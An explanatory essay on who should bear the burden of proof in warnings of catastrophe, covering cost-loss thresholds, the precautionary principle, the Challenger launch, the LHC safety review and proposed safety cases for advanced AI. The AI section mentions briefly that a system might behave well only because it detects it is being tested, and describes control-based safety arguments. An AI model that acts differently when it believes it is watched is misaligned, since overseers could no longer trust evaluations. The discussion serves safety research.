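# Burden of proof, false alarms and incentives in warnings of catastrophe

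## Burdens of proof, two kinds of error and the threshold for acting

Warnings of catastrophe often lead to an argument about who bears the burden of proof. The side that bears it must give evidence for its claim, and loses by default if it doesn't. Some people want whoever gives the warning to prove the danger, while others want those who doubt the danger to prove that it is absent. Both camps know Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. A boy guarding the village sheep shouts that a wolf is attacking them, and the villagers run out to help but find no wolf. After this happens two or three times, a wolf does come. The boy shouts again, but nobody moves, and the wolf eats the flock.

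In the fable the boy is lying, and the traditional moral is that nobody believes a liar even when he tells the truth. People now also say that someone "cried wolf" when that person sincerely reported a danger and nothing came of it. Unlike the liar, an honest lookout who sees something grey at the edge of the wood does not know whether there is a wolf, and may be right to shout even if it turns out to be a dog. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) retells the story with an honest boy who thinks in probabilities, and suggests that his only mistake may have been to overestimate the villagers' rationality. The paper's arithmetic, given below, depends on distinctions that the phrase "burden of proof" tends to blur.

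### What to believe, who argues next, what to do

The phrase "burden of proof" covers at least three questions: what a person should believe about the danger, whose turn it is to argue, and what people should do while the matter is unsettled.

On belief, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, speak of an "attitudinal" burden, the requirement to have enough evidence for whatever view one holds. They argue that this burden falls evenly when truth is the only aim. Whatever raises the probability of a wolf by ten points lowers the probability of no wolf by the same ten points, so neither view can get by on weaker evidence than the other. Someone with no evidence at all is not entitled to "there is no wolf", only to "I don't know". (The rarity of wolves is evidence too, and it counts like any other.)

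Aijaz and colleagues call the requirement to produce evidence at a given point in a discussion the "dialectical" burden, and this burden can move from one side to the other. In one of their examples, a traveller who is late for an appointment reaches an unexpected fork. At first nobody has to argue for left over right. Once the traveller finds good evidence for left, anyone who prefers right has to give a reason for reopening the question. Going left still takes exactly as much evidence to justify as going right. The burden moves for the sake of efficiency, since people cannot go over all the old ground every time someone objects. For the same reason, a person who announces cold fusion has to come with arguments. If they have none, that is a reason to move on to other business, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

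The question of what to do is different, because mistakes in one direction can do far more harm than mistakes in the other. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, describe a handyman who comes to clean a house's upstairs gutters and finds his ladder too short. The householder offers him another. He should not climb it without good evidence that it is safe, because a fall would be much worse than a dirty gutter. Aijaz and colleagues, discussing the same example, add that he can refuse to climb without having any opinion about whether the ladder is safe. Similarly, a criminal court that acquits for lack of proof treats the accused as innocent without finding that he did not commit the crime.

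Aijaz and colleagues classify the ladder case under the attitudinal burden, as one where the burden is uneven because the stakes are. It deserves separate treatment, though, because many bad arguments about risk draw conclusions about action from claims about belief, or the reverse. "You have not shown that it will happen" is a claim about belief, and it does not follow that we need do nothing. "This is too serious to ignore" is a claim about action, which may be true of a very unlikely danger and gives no reason to think the danger likely.

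### Doubters and proposers

A second confusion is about who should carry the burden of proof. Here, the warner is the person who says a danger is likely enough to justify precautions, and the doubter is the person who denies this. Neither is necessarily the person who wants to take the risk.

Suppose a company wants to build a dam, an engineer warns that the valley wall may give way, and a geologist at a distant university thinks the wall is sound. The company, as the proposer, would create the risk and take the profit, and it has the drilling samples. Those are decent reasons for making the company show that the dam is safe, but they don't apply to the geologist, who only holds an opinion.

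The best-known statement that places a burden on this side of the argument applies to people who propose an activity. It came from the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met to define the precautionary principle, the idea that serious threats can justify action before science has settled them. Their text, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". That covers the dam company, but it is less clear whether it covers the geologist. Some dangers, such as an asteroid impact, have no proposer, so disputes about them involve only warners and doubters.

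People who propose precautions are also asking others to accept losses on uncertain evidence, as when an official wants to evacuate a town because of a volcano. The encyclopedia recommends asking what someone has to prove, who has to supply the evidence, and how strong it must be, instead of talking about "shifting" the burden.

### False alarms and missed threats

People deciding how to respond to a possible danger can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning after which the harm does not occur. A missed threat is a harm that occurs without a warning or after a warning that nobody heeded. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers first run out when there is no wolf and later lose the flock by ignoring a true warning.

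Statisticians make a similar distinction. A type I error, or false positive, is asserting a connection that does not exist, and a type II error, or false negative, is failing to detect one that does. A virus scanner makes a type I error when it blocks a harmless program and a type II error when it lets a virus through. A false positive is a wrong conclusion, but a false alarm, as defined here, need not involve one, because the definition depends only on what happened afterwards and not on whether the warning was justified when it was given.

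Suppose a warner says there is a 5% chance of a flood, and the evidence supports exactly that figure. On average, the flood comes in one case out of 20. The other 19 warnings go on record as false alarms, even though the warner got the probability right every time. The chance that 20 independent warnings of this kind all pass without a flood is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Roulston and Smith dislike the term "false alarm" because it encourages people to think they can mark a single probability forecast right or wrong, when even a perfect forecaster would keep producing "false" alarms.

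When a precaution prevents the event, a correct warning can look like a false alarm. Boarding up windows doesn't stop a storm, so people can still see whether the forecast was right. But if the villagers' shouting drives off an unseen wolf, they will count the boy's warning as another false alarm.

### The action threshold

Weather forecasters use a standard method, the cost-loss model, to work out how many false alarms are worth tolerating. It needs only two numbers, the cost C of a precaution and the loss L if the harm strikes without it. We assume for now that the precaution works completely.

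| | Harm would occur | Harm would not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

Let p be the probability of the harm. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pL on average. So the precaution is the cheaper choice when C is less than pL, that is, when

p > C/L.

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives users of European weather forecasts the same rule. If protection costs a tenth of the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

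Roulston and Smith assign dollar values to the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour lose $60 by answering the boy's call. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each does $600 of damage. The threshold is therefore 60/600, so an honest boy should shout when he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. If he does, as many as 90% of his shouts may be false alarms. Yet the villagers in the story stopped believing him when about two alarms in three had been false, which suggests to Roulston and Smith that the villagers had not made this calculation.

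Most precautions work only partly. Suppose that a precaution averts a fraction e of the loss. Someone who takes it pays C and still expects to lose the remainder, (1 − e)pL. The precaution is worth taking when C + (1 − e)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to

p > C/(eL).

If the villagers save only half the sheep they would otherwise have lost, their threshold doubles to 20%. If they save only a tenth, it reaches 100%, and they gain nothing on balance by going out even when they can see the wolf. A doubter can therefore agree completely with a warner about the danger and still reject the precaution because it would not help much.

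Catastrophes lower the threshold for acting because L, the loss, is so large. If the loss is 100 times C, the cost of a precaution that fully averts it, the threshold is 1%. Among 100 separate warnings that each have a 1% probability, on average one harm is real. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives a formula for the average expense of using a set of forecasts, which adds C for every hit or false alarm and L for every miss, then divides by the number of forecasts. Heeding all 100 warnings costs 100C in total, and ignoring them all costs L on average, which is also 100C, so the two policies break even at the threshold. At 2% per warning, heeding them all still costs 100C but ignoring them costs 200C on average, even though about 98 of the 100 warnings are false alarms.

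The figure of 99 to 1 holds only for warnings exactly at the threshold. A community that acts on every warning above 1% will also act on warnings of 10% and 60%, which come true more often. The false alarm ratio, which Roulston and Smith call the false alarm rate, is the share of all warnings that are not followed by harm. It depends on how the probabilities are distributed above the threshold. If every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, the ratio under their formula is (1 − threshold)/2, or 49.5% for a threshold of 1%. If most warnings cluster just above 1%, as one would expect with rare events, the ratio is closer to 99%.

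Some organisations already work this way deliberately. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre describes a scheme in which aid agencies, weather services and local communities agree in advance on actions worth taking once a forecast reaches a set probability, with money ready for each. The scheme's designers accept that they will sometimes have "acted in vain".

The sum ignores any loss of credibility from repeated false alarms, and it assumes that whoever pays C also stands to lose L. The dam company would pay for a stronger wall, but the people downstream would drown if it failed, so the two have different thresholds even if they agree about the rock. This is one reason Roulston and Smith prefer forecasters to state probabilities. A forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" has to assume something about listeners' costs and losses, whereas listeners who are given a probability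 can use their own.

### Speculative risks and the three positions

The threshold is useful only to someone who has a value for p. A weather service can check its probabilities by taking every day on which it forecast a 10% chance of rain and counting how often it rained. Nobody can check p this way for a speculative catastrophic risk (a possible very large harm for which the evidence is mainly argument or models), because there are no past cases to count.

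A clean record is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than one might hope. A danger with a 1% chance of striking in any year has about a 37% chance of not striking in a century, so a hundred years without a catastrophe cannot rule it out, and a new technology has a shorter record than that.

Decision theorists speak of "risk" when people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them, "uncertainty" when people know the outcomes but have no precise and meaningful probabilities, and "ignorance" when the list of outcomes is incomplete. Speculative catastrophes mostly involve uncertainty, with some ignorance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people usually have some vague sense of how likely things are, even when they cannot defend a number. That vague sense may not be enough to decide whether to act. If the threshold for acting is 1%, a warner who says 3%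 and a doubter who says 0.3% disagree about what to do, and neither can point to a tally that would settle it.

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody can establish p. One view is that doubters must disprove the danger, so precautions go ahead until someone shows that the harm is unlikely enough to ignore. The opposite view is that the warner must prove it, in line with a maxim from one of Berkeley's dialogues, quoted by Dare and Kingsbury, that proof "should lie on him who has the affirmative". A third view is that neither side carries a special burden, and everyone must give reasons for any probability they propose. Dare and Kingsbury defend this third view for inquiry that aims at truth, but they make an exception for safety, where they think the burden belongs on claims that would put other people at risk if someone relied on them.

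## The case for making those who deny the danger prove safety

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early defence of the first view, that doubters must disprove the danger. He argued that when forecasters disagree about where a powerful technology is heading, people should pay more heed to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He called this a heuristic of fear. Earlier generations could mostly harm themselves and their neighbours, but modern technology can affect the whole planet and people not yet born. Jonas thought people may gamble with their own possessions, and sometimes with other people's, but never with the existence of humanity, however good the prize.

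In a passage that appears in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas also writes that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and that it would be deeply unjust to deride the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly. That seems fair when a warning changed what people did, but it does not defend a warner whom everybody ignored and who turned out to be wrong anyway.

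The heuristic is easier to defend as advice about what to do than as a rule about what to believe. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way of applying it is to give evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected that people who did this would discount evidence in one direction only, and that their picture of the world would get steadily worse, which might do more harm than good in the end. Defenders answer that regulators have a different job from scientists and can treat a substance as dangerous for the time being without believing that it is. Toxicologists, for example, often set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100, and they can do this without believing that humans are 100 times as sensitive as rats.

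### From Wingspread to a legal rule

The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, from a 1998 conference, calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponent. It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who might be harmed, and for an examination of all the alternatives, including no action. It does not specify how much proof would be enough.

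The American law professor Noah Sachs defends a narrower version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). Under his definition of the strong principle, when an activity or product poses serious threats to health or the environment, the presumption is that government should regulate it, even if scientists do not fully understand the threat. Whoever proposes the activity then has the burden of overcoming that presumption. Sachs added the word "serious", which the Wingspread participants had left out, because bans and warning labels cost money and governments should not impose them for trivial dangers or where there is no credible evidence of a risk.

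The weak precautionary principle allows governments to act early but doesn't make early action the default. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, 172 countries agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

American drug law shows how much the default can matter. Before 1962, a new drug application counted as approved unless the government issued an order against it. Since then, manufacturers have had to wait for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug before selling it. A drug about which the agency has reached no conclusion, which could once have gone on sale, now has to stay off the market.

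Critics often assume that the strong principle demands proof of zero risk. The science writer Ronald Bailey compared it to asking a newborn baby to prove that it will never grow up to be a serial killer. Sachs agrees that nobody could meet such a standard, and leaves the legislature to choose a different one. The legislature might ask the proponent to show that there is no substantial risk to health, that the benefits exceed the costs, or that the plant meets a list of safety requirements. The precaution in the meantime can be a warning label, a limit on where the activity takes place, or protective equipment for workers, rather than a ban.

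His version also puts a burden on the warner. If regulation can't start without credible evidence of a serious threat, someone has to produce that evidence before the proponent has anything to answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that divides the burden explicitly. Opponents of an activity would give some evidence that it might do serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would supply information about the activity to get approval.

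### Four reasons, and whom they bind

The most familiar reason for requiring proof of safety is that the stakes are unequal. A regulator who wrongly keeps a harmless chemical off the market deprives people of a useful product, while one who wrongly admits a dangerous chemical may discover the mistake after decades of cancers. Sachs therefore wants the law to put more weight on avoiding missed threats, and he accepts that it will sometimes act too early or too harshly against a risk that later looks mild. This fits the action threshold, which is low when the possible loss is very large. But people still need some estimate of the probability, and the size of the loss doesn't depend on who is speaking.

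Irreversibility strengthens the argument, because people cannot learn from a mistake they do not survive. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors, develops this point using the idea of "ruin", a loss from which there is no recovery, as when a gambler loses his last chip. Averaging gains and losses makes sense only for a player who can keep playing, because a ruined player cannot collect the later gains that the average includes.

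Small risks of ruin also add up. If each use of a technology carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance of surviving 5,000 uses is below 1%. Taleb and his co-authors conclude that an action suspected of threatening severe global harm should wait until it is nearly certain to be safe, and that its proponents must prove this. They don't apply this rule to local harms, which ordinary risk management can handle.

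The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If experience halves it after every use, the total risk is 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 and so on, which never exceeds 1 in 500. Refusing a technology can also risk ruin, since a civilisation without rockets could not deflect an asteroid. And if ruin is treated as an infinite loss, the action threshold is zero, so any possibility of ruin is enough to forbid an action. Every action probably carries some such possibility, and so does doing nothing. So the argument works best where the danger is specific, the exposure recurs, and waiting is not itself very dangerous.

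The other two reasons concern information. A company usually knows more about its product than a regulator or a neighbour does, and it can run tests that they cannot. The burden of proof also affects whether it wants to run them. Sachs gives the example of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as the law stood when he was writing. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to prove "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, so a manufacturer that ran no tests left the agency with little evidence. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls avoiding tests in this way "strategic ignorance". The threat of lawsuits may strengthen the incentive not to test, because people who sue a manufacturer can demand to see its test results.

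After 35 years, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered American commerce, and the EPA had used its main power to restrict just five. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the agency's ban on most uses of asbestos, a known cause of cancer, partly because the agency had not compared the costs and benefits of milder measures. The European Union chose the opposite default in its chemicals regulation, REACH, under the slogan "No Data, No Market". A firm that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical has to submit a basic set of toxicity data before it can sell it there. (Congress amended the American law in 2016, and the EPA now has to reach a finding on the risk of a new chemical before anyone manufactures it.)

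I think this is the strongest of the four reasons because it depends least on guessing the probability of harm, though someone competent has to judge whether the burden of proof has been met.

A firm that runs its own tests has an incentive to get good results, and Sachs concedes that an underfunded agency's review may provide only the appearance of scrutiny. He cites the lax oversight before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

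Both reasons about information apply only to someone who controls the activity. Putting a burden of proof on the distant geologist who thinks the dam's valley wall is sound would produce no new tests. Unequal stakes and irreversibility still matter in disputes where nobody proposes anything, but there they are reasons for everyone to be careful, not reasons for the doubter in particular to prove safety. Sachs accepts a limit of this kind. Natural disasters, contagious diseases and old waste sites have no proponent who could carry the burden, and he thinks arguing about the burden of proof over climate change would only distract from cutting emissions.

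A doubter who proposes nothing still has some burden of proof. If the geologist says only that the wall will probably hold, she needs evidence for that, as anyone would for any opinion. If she adds that there is no need to strengthen the wall, she is claiming that the probability of collapse is below the action threshold. When the threshold is 1%, being 95% sure that the wall will hold is not enough, because that leaves a 5% chance of collapse. Pointing out that nobody has proved the danger is not enough either. She may also take on a heavier burden if people stay in the valley because of what she says, which is the exception for safety that Dare and Kingsbury allow.

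### The Challenger launch

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known case in which the burden of proof ended up on those who warned of danger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA managers. The engineers feared that the unusually cold weather forecast for the launch site would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints and let hot gas escape. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

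The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. The launch at 53°F had done the worst damage to the seals, but gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and no shuttle had flown at the temperatures forecast. NASA managers challenged the recommendation not to launch. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

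Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later told the presidential commission that investigated the accident that contractors normally had to show the shuttle was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove it was not. They couldn't, because the data didn't settle the question, so the launch went ahead. Under the usual rule, the same data would have kept the shuttle on the ground until the weather warmed up.

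The 24 earlier shuttle missions had all returned safely, which may have made the managers overconfident. A shuttle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would still have about a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely. A delay would have done much less harm than the loss of a crew, so even a low probability of disaster was enough to justify one.

Challenger is good evidence for putting the burden of proof on people who want to launch something. It is weak evidence for putting it on everyone who doubts a danger, because the doubters who mattered that night also wanted to launch. A single disaster also cannot show how often similar worries would have delayed a safe launch.

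### Does the principle forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the strong principle comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he accepts the weak version, which he calls a truism, though a useful one when people demand certainty before acting. He rejects the strong version because he thinks it gives no direction. Every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

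Long drug trials protect patients from dangerous drugs, but they also keep good drugs from patients who may die waiting. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, adds cases in which the precaution creates a new danger. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If strict limits on arsenic make tap water expensive, some households may switch to private wells with worse contamination.

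Sunstein also quantifies the problem using a US proposal to lower the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might have been causing over 100 deaths a year, but the new one might prevent as few as six, at a cost of more than $200 million a year. Spending on that scale may itself cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost. At those rates, spending $200 million a year would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of the estimates, and researchers dispute whether the effect is real. But someone who must guard against every plausible worst case would have to guard against these possible deaths too.

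He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, but may never think about others, such as heat waves.

Sachs replies that Sunstein is attacking an extreme version of the principle, which requires regulation of any possible risk, even on speculative evidence and at high cost. This is only partly fair, because although Sunstein does define the principle that way, he also says that a risk must reach some threshold of scientific plausibility, which then creates "something like a presumption" in favour of strict regulation. That is fairly close to Sachs's own first clause. The main difference is that Sunstein sets the threshold very low, while Sachs requires a serious threat and lets the proponent win approval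 by showing that the risk is acceptable.

His better reply is that governments already use the strong principle and are still able to act. All 50 American states make doctors prove their qualifications before they practise. This reduces the number of doctors, and some patients presumably die because they can't get one, yet few people would call it equally precautionary to let anybody perform surgery. Laws can also allow for the risks that precaution itself creates. The FDA has faster procedures for promising drugs. The Stockholm Convention bans the pesticide DDT worldwide but lets countries register for an exemption to control the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Under REACH, a manufacturer can get permission to sell a chemical of very high concern by showing, among other things, that its benefits to society outweigh its risks.

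These examples answer the charge that the principle is unworkable. They don't fully answer Sunstein's objection, because in each of them somebody had already decided which risk mattered more. Licensing doctors seems obviously cautious because we think untrained surgeons would kill more people than a shortage of trained ones does. The malaria exemption came from comparing two harms, and the negotiators could not have made that comparison using the precautionary principle alone. Sachs also points out that the United States built a very innovative drug industry under FDA review. That shows the burden did not stop progress, but the industry's record does not include the patients who died before a drug reached them.

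Sunstein's criticism holds for a principle that applies to every risk at once, but Sachs has a workable rule for particular kinds of activity, provided that a legislature first considers the rule's drawbacks. Sachs himself says that the rule should not be universal, and that liability and insurance deal well enough with things like chainsaws and skydiving. Legislators often cannot quantify the risks on both sides but still have to choose a default, and the four reasons above can help them choose.

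### What proof of safety could look like

A drug company can test a new medicine on a few volunteers before selling it to millions, but nobody can run such a trial for an activity that might destroy the world the first time it goes wrong. Physicists faced this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Some critics feared that its collisions could create microscopic black holes or other exotic objects that would consume the Earth.

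CERN commissioned safety reviews before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by the physicist John Ellis and four colleagues, relied heavily on a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Earth for billions of years without destroying it, and some had more energy than the collider can produce.

This argument has a gap. Anything a cosmic ray created would probably be moving fast enough to fly straight through the planet, whereas a collider might produce something slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes of the dangerous kind. Cosmic rays strike these stars too, and old ones still exist. The proponent could therefore offer evidence from outside its own laboratory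 that anyone with the right training could check. This was especially important because most of the people who wrote the review worked at CERN.

Even a good argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

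P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

A safety report normally gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is right. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

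Refining the calculation would hardly help. If the physicists lowered their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. A second argument without the first one's weaknesses could help much more. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the risk from flawed arguments would drop to one in a billion. Real arguments about the same machine usually share some physics, so the improvement would be smaller.

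The weak spot in the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument leaves people with whatever estimate of the risk they had before they read it, and doesn't show that the collider is dangerous. A physicist might put that estimate far below 1 in 1,000, and there are no past cases to check it against. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg did not conclude that the collider was dangerous, but their formula limits what a proponent can prove. No single argument can show that a risk is much smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. A legislature that required proof that a risk was as low as one in a billion might be asking for something nobody could supply.

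### Safety cases for AI

Some researchers want to place a similar burden on companies that develop advanced AI. In *Affirmative Safety*, Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of high-risk systems to show that they are keeping the risks below agreed limits. The evidence would cover both the system and the company, including the company's information security and emergency plans.

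A developer could present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer might make. The developer could argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that outside controls would prevent it from causing one. If the system could cause a catastrophe despite those controls, the developer could argue that the system is trustworthy. For still more powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

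The argument from inability is probably the easiest to check, because testers can give a system dangerous tasks and see whether it fails. But it stops working once systems are capable enough to succeed, and testers may miss abilities that better prompting or extra tools would reveal. The argument from trustworthiness is harder to test, since a system might behave well because it has detected the test. AI developers also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray record, a long natural history of similar events that ended harmlessly. P(not A), the chance that the safety case is flawed, could therefore be much higher than 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 10, and a flawed case carried a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the risk would be at least 1 in 1,000, however small a figure the developer had calculated.

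A safety case that a developer writes just before release comes too late to address any harm the system could do during training or internal testing. To cover those stages, the developer would have to make its case before anyone could measure what the new system can do, using evidence from earlier models and the safeguards around the new one.

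## The case for making those who warn prove the danger

A company that has to prove its product safe has no natural point at which to stop ruling out dangers, because a critic can always think of another. The opposite rule avoids this problem by requiring whoever warns of a danger to prove it first, and it lets everyone else carry on as before until then.

### Russell's teapot

In his 1952 article *Is There a God?*, Bertrand Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars and is too small for even the best telescopes to see. Nobody could disprove the claim, but Russell thought it would be nonsense to conclude that nobody may doubt it. Although he was writing about religion, the same reasoning applies to warnings, since being unable to disprove a warning is no reason to believe it.

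Some negatives are easy to prove. Anyone can show that there is no elephant in the kitchen by looking. The teapot is difficult because the claim covers a vast region and every failed search can be explained away. People can defend warnings in the same way. Suppose a warner says that a food additive causes cancer, and answers every reassuring study by saying that the tumours must take longer to appear. Eventually no result could count against the warning. A government that banned the additive on this basis would have no way of finding out that it should lift the ban, which is a good reason not to let such claims decide policy.

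Someone who warns of human extinction usually describes steps that would lead up to it, and people can often test those steps separately. The warning as a whole seems untestable for another reason, since nobody would be left to record that it had come true. Russell's example also relies on our knowing that teapots come from potteries and that in 1952 nobody could have launched one into orbit around the Sun. We often know much less about what a new technology can do, so our doubts about its dangers may be less well founded.

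### Limited money and lost freedom

People can imagine dangers much faster than they can investigate them. The economics blogger Noah Smith lists some in *My thoughts on AI safety*. Synthetic biology might kill everyone, and video games might absorb people so much that they stop having children. Universal literacy and lower child mortality may already have doomed humanity to dwindle away. If guarding against each such danger cost a thousandth of national income, guarding against a thousand would use all of it.

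Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make a similar point about artificial intelligence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They think a superintelligent system (one better than humans at almost any cognitive task) could conceivably wipe out humanity, but that this is very unlikely. They would fund some research on the risk. They argue, however, that making it a global priority would draw attention away from harms such as surveillance and disinformation, because governments can pass only so many laws in a year and researchers cannot study everything.

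Whether attention to one danger takes attention away from another is a factual question. One version of the complaint is that talk of extinction distracts by increasing hype and investment in AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence of this effect. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then increased worry about extinction. In any case, limited money is a reason to rank dangers by how likely they are, how bad they would be and how much a precaution would help, rather than to ignore every danger that nobody has proved.

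Restrictions also stop people from doing things that they want to do and that may benefit others. Criminal courts make the prosecution prove guilt because punishing an innocent person is such a serious mistake. Emergency rooms, by contrast, examine many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) takes both examples from his colleague Heather Douglas, who uses them to show that how bad each error would be should affect how we decide. People who put the burden of proof on those who warn see a ban as something like a conviction, whereas Price thinks a possible catastrophe is more like a possible heart attack.

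The history of encryption partly supports the comparison with a conviction. The US government once argued that encryption software would help criminals hide their messages. It restricted exports, proposed giving the authorities a way into the software, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell this story in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight Institute. One case cannot show how often restrictions are mistaken, but this one shows that a government may restrict a technology without realising how much benefit it is giving up.

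### Bare possibilities on both sides

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson considers a rule that forbids anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe, however unlikely. Under this rule, governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions, because the emissions might make the planet uninhabitable. But the rule also forbids the cuts, because they might conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which might bring militarists to power, who might start a nuclear war.

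Manson's objection goes further than Sunstein's, which relied on side effects of precaution for which he had at least some evidence. Manson's requires only an imagined side effect, and someone can imagine one for any precaution.

An old objection of the same kind applies to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should try to believe in God because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. The real god might be a jealous one who keeps the worst part of hell for people who took Pascal's advice. In that case, by the same reasoning, they should not try to believe.

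Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, attributes the difficulty to treating the loss as infinite. If emitting and cutting emissions each have some chance of causing an infinite loss, both are infinitely bad, however small those chances are. The end of humanity would be an enormous but finite loss, so the probabilities matter, and Rendall argues that high emissions are much more likely than emission cuts to ruin the planet. This answers Manson only if the person warning has some reason to think catastrophe is more likely with the activity than without it.

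### Pascal's mugging

Finite losses bring a problem of their own, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until even a tiny chance that he is telling the truth seems to make handing over the wallet a good bargain.

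A precaution is worth its cost C whenever the probability p times the loss L is greater than C. Suppose a stranger asks for $10 to prevent a catastrophe, and the listener thinks there is one chance in a trillion that the story is true. If the stranger says the damage would be $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1, and the listener should keep the money. If the stranger says $100 trillion, the expected loss is $100, and the listener should pay, although the stranger has offered no new evidence. Whatever probability above zero the listener chooses, the stranger could justify a demand for any sum by naming a loss greater than C/p.

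One response is to assign lower probabilities to larger claimed losses. If the probability p is never more than k/L, where L is the claimed loss and k is a fixed amount, then the expected loss pL is never more than k, and the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. This seems reasonable when the only evidence for the size of the loss is the stranger's word. It is less convincing when other people can check the facts that determine the size, as they can for an asteroid ten kilometres wide.

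Richards and colleagues think the usual argument about AI extinction is a version of Pascal's wager. If a small chance of extinction outweighs everything else, they ask, why not outlaw the chips that AI runs on, or bomb the data centres? The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, replies that the argument doesn't require tiny probabilities or infinite losses. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. Few people would ignore a 5% chance of death on a flight. Even if a small risk is enough to justify acting, a drastic measure still has to work and must not create a worse danger, and bombing data centres might start a war. But Bengio's reply depends on whether the 5% is a meaningful estimate.

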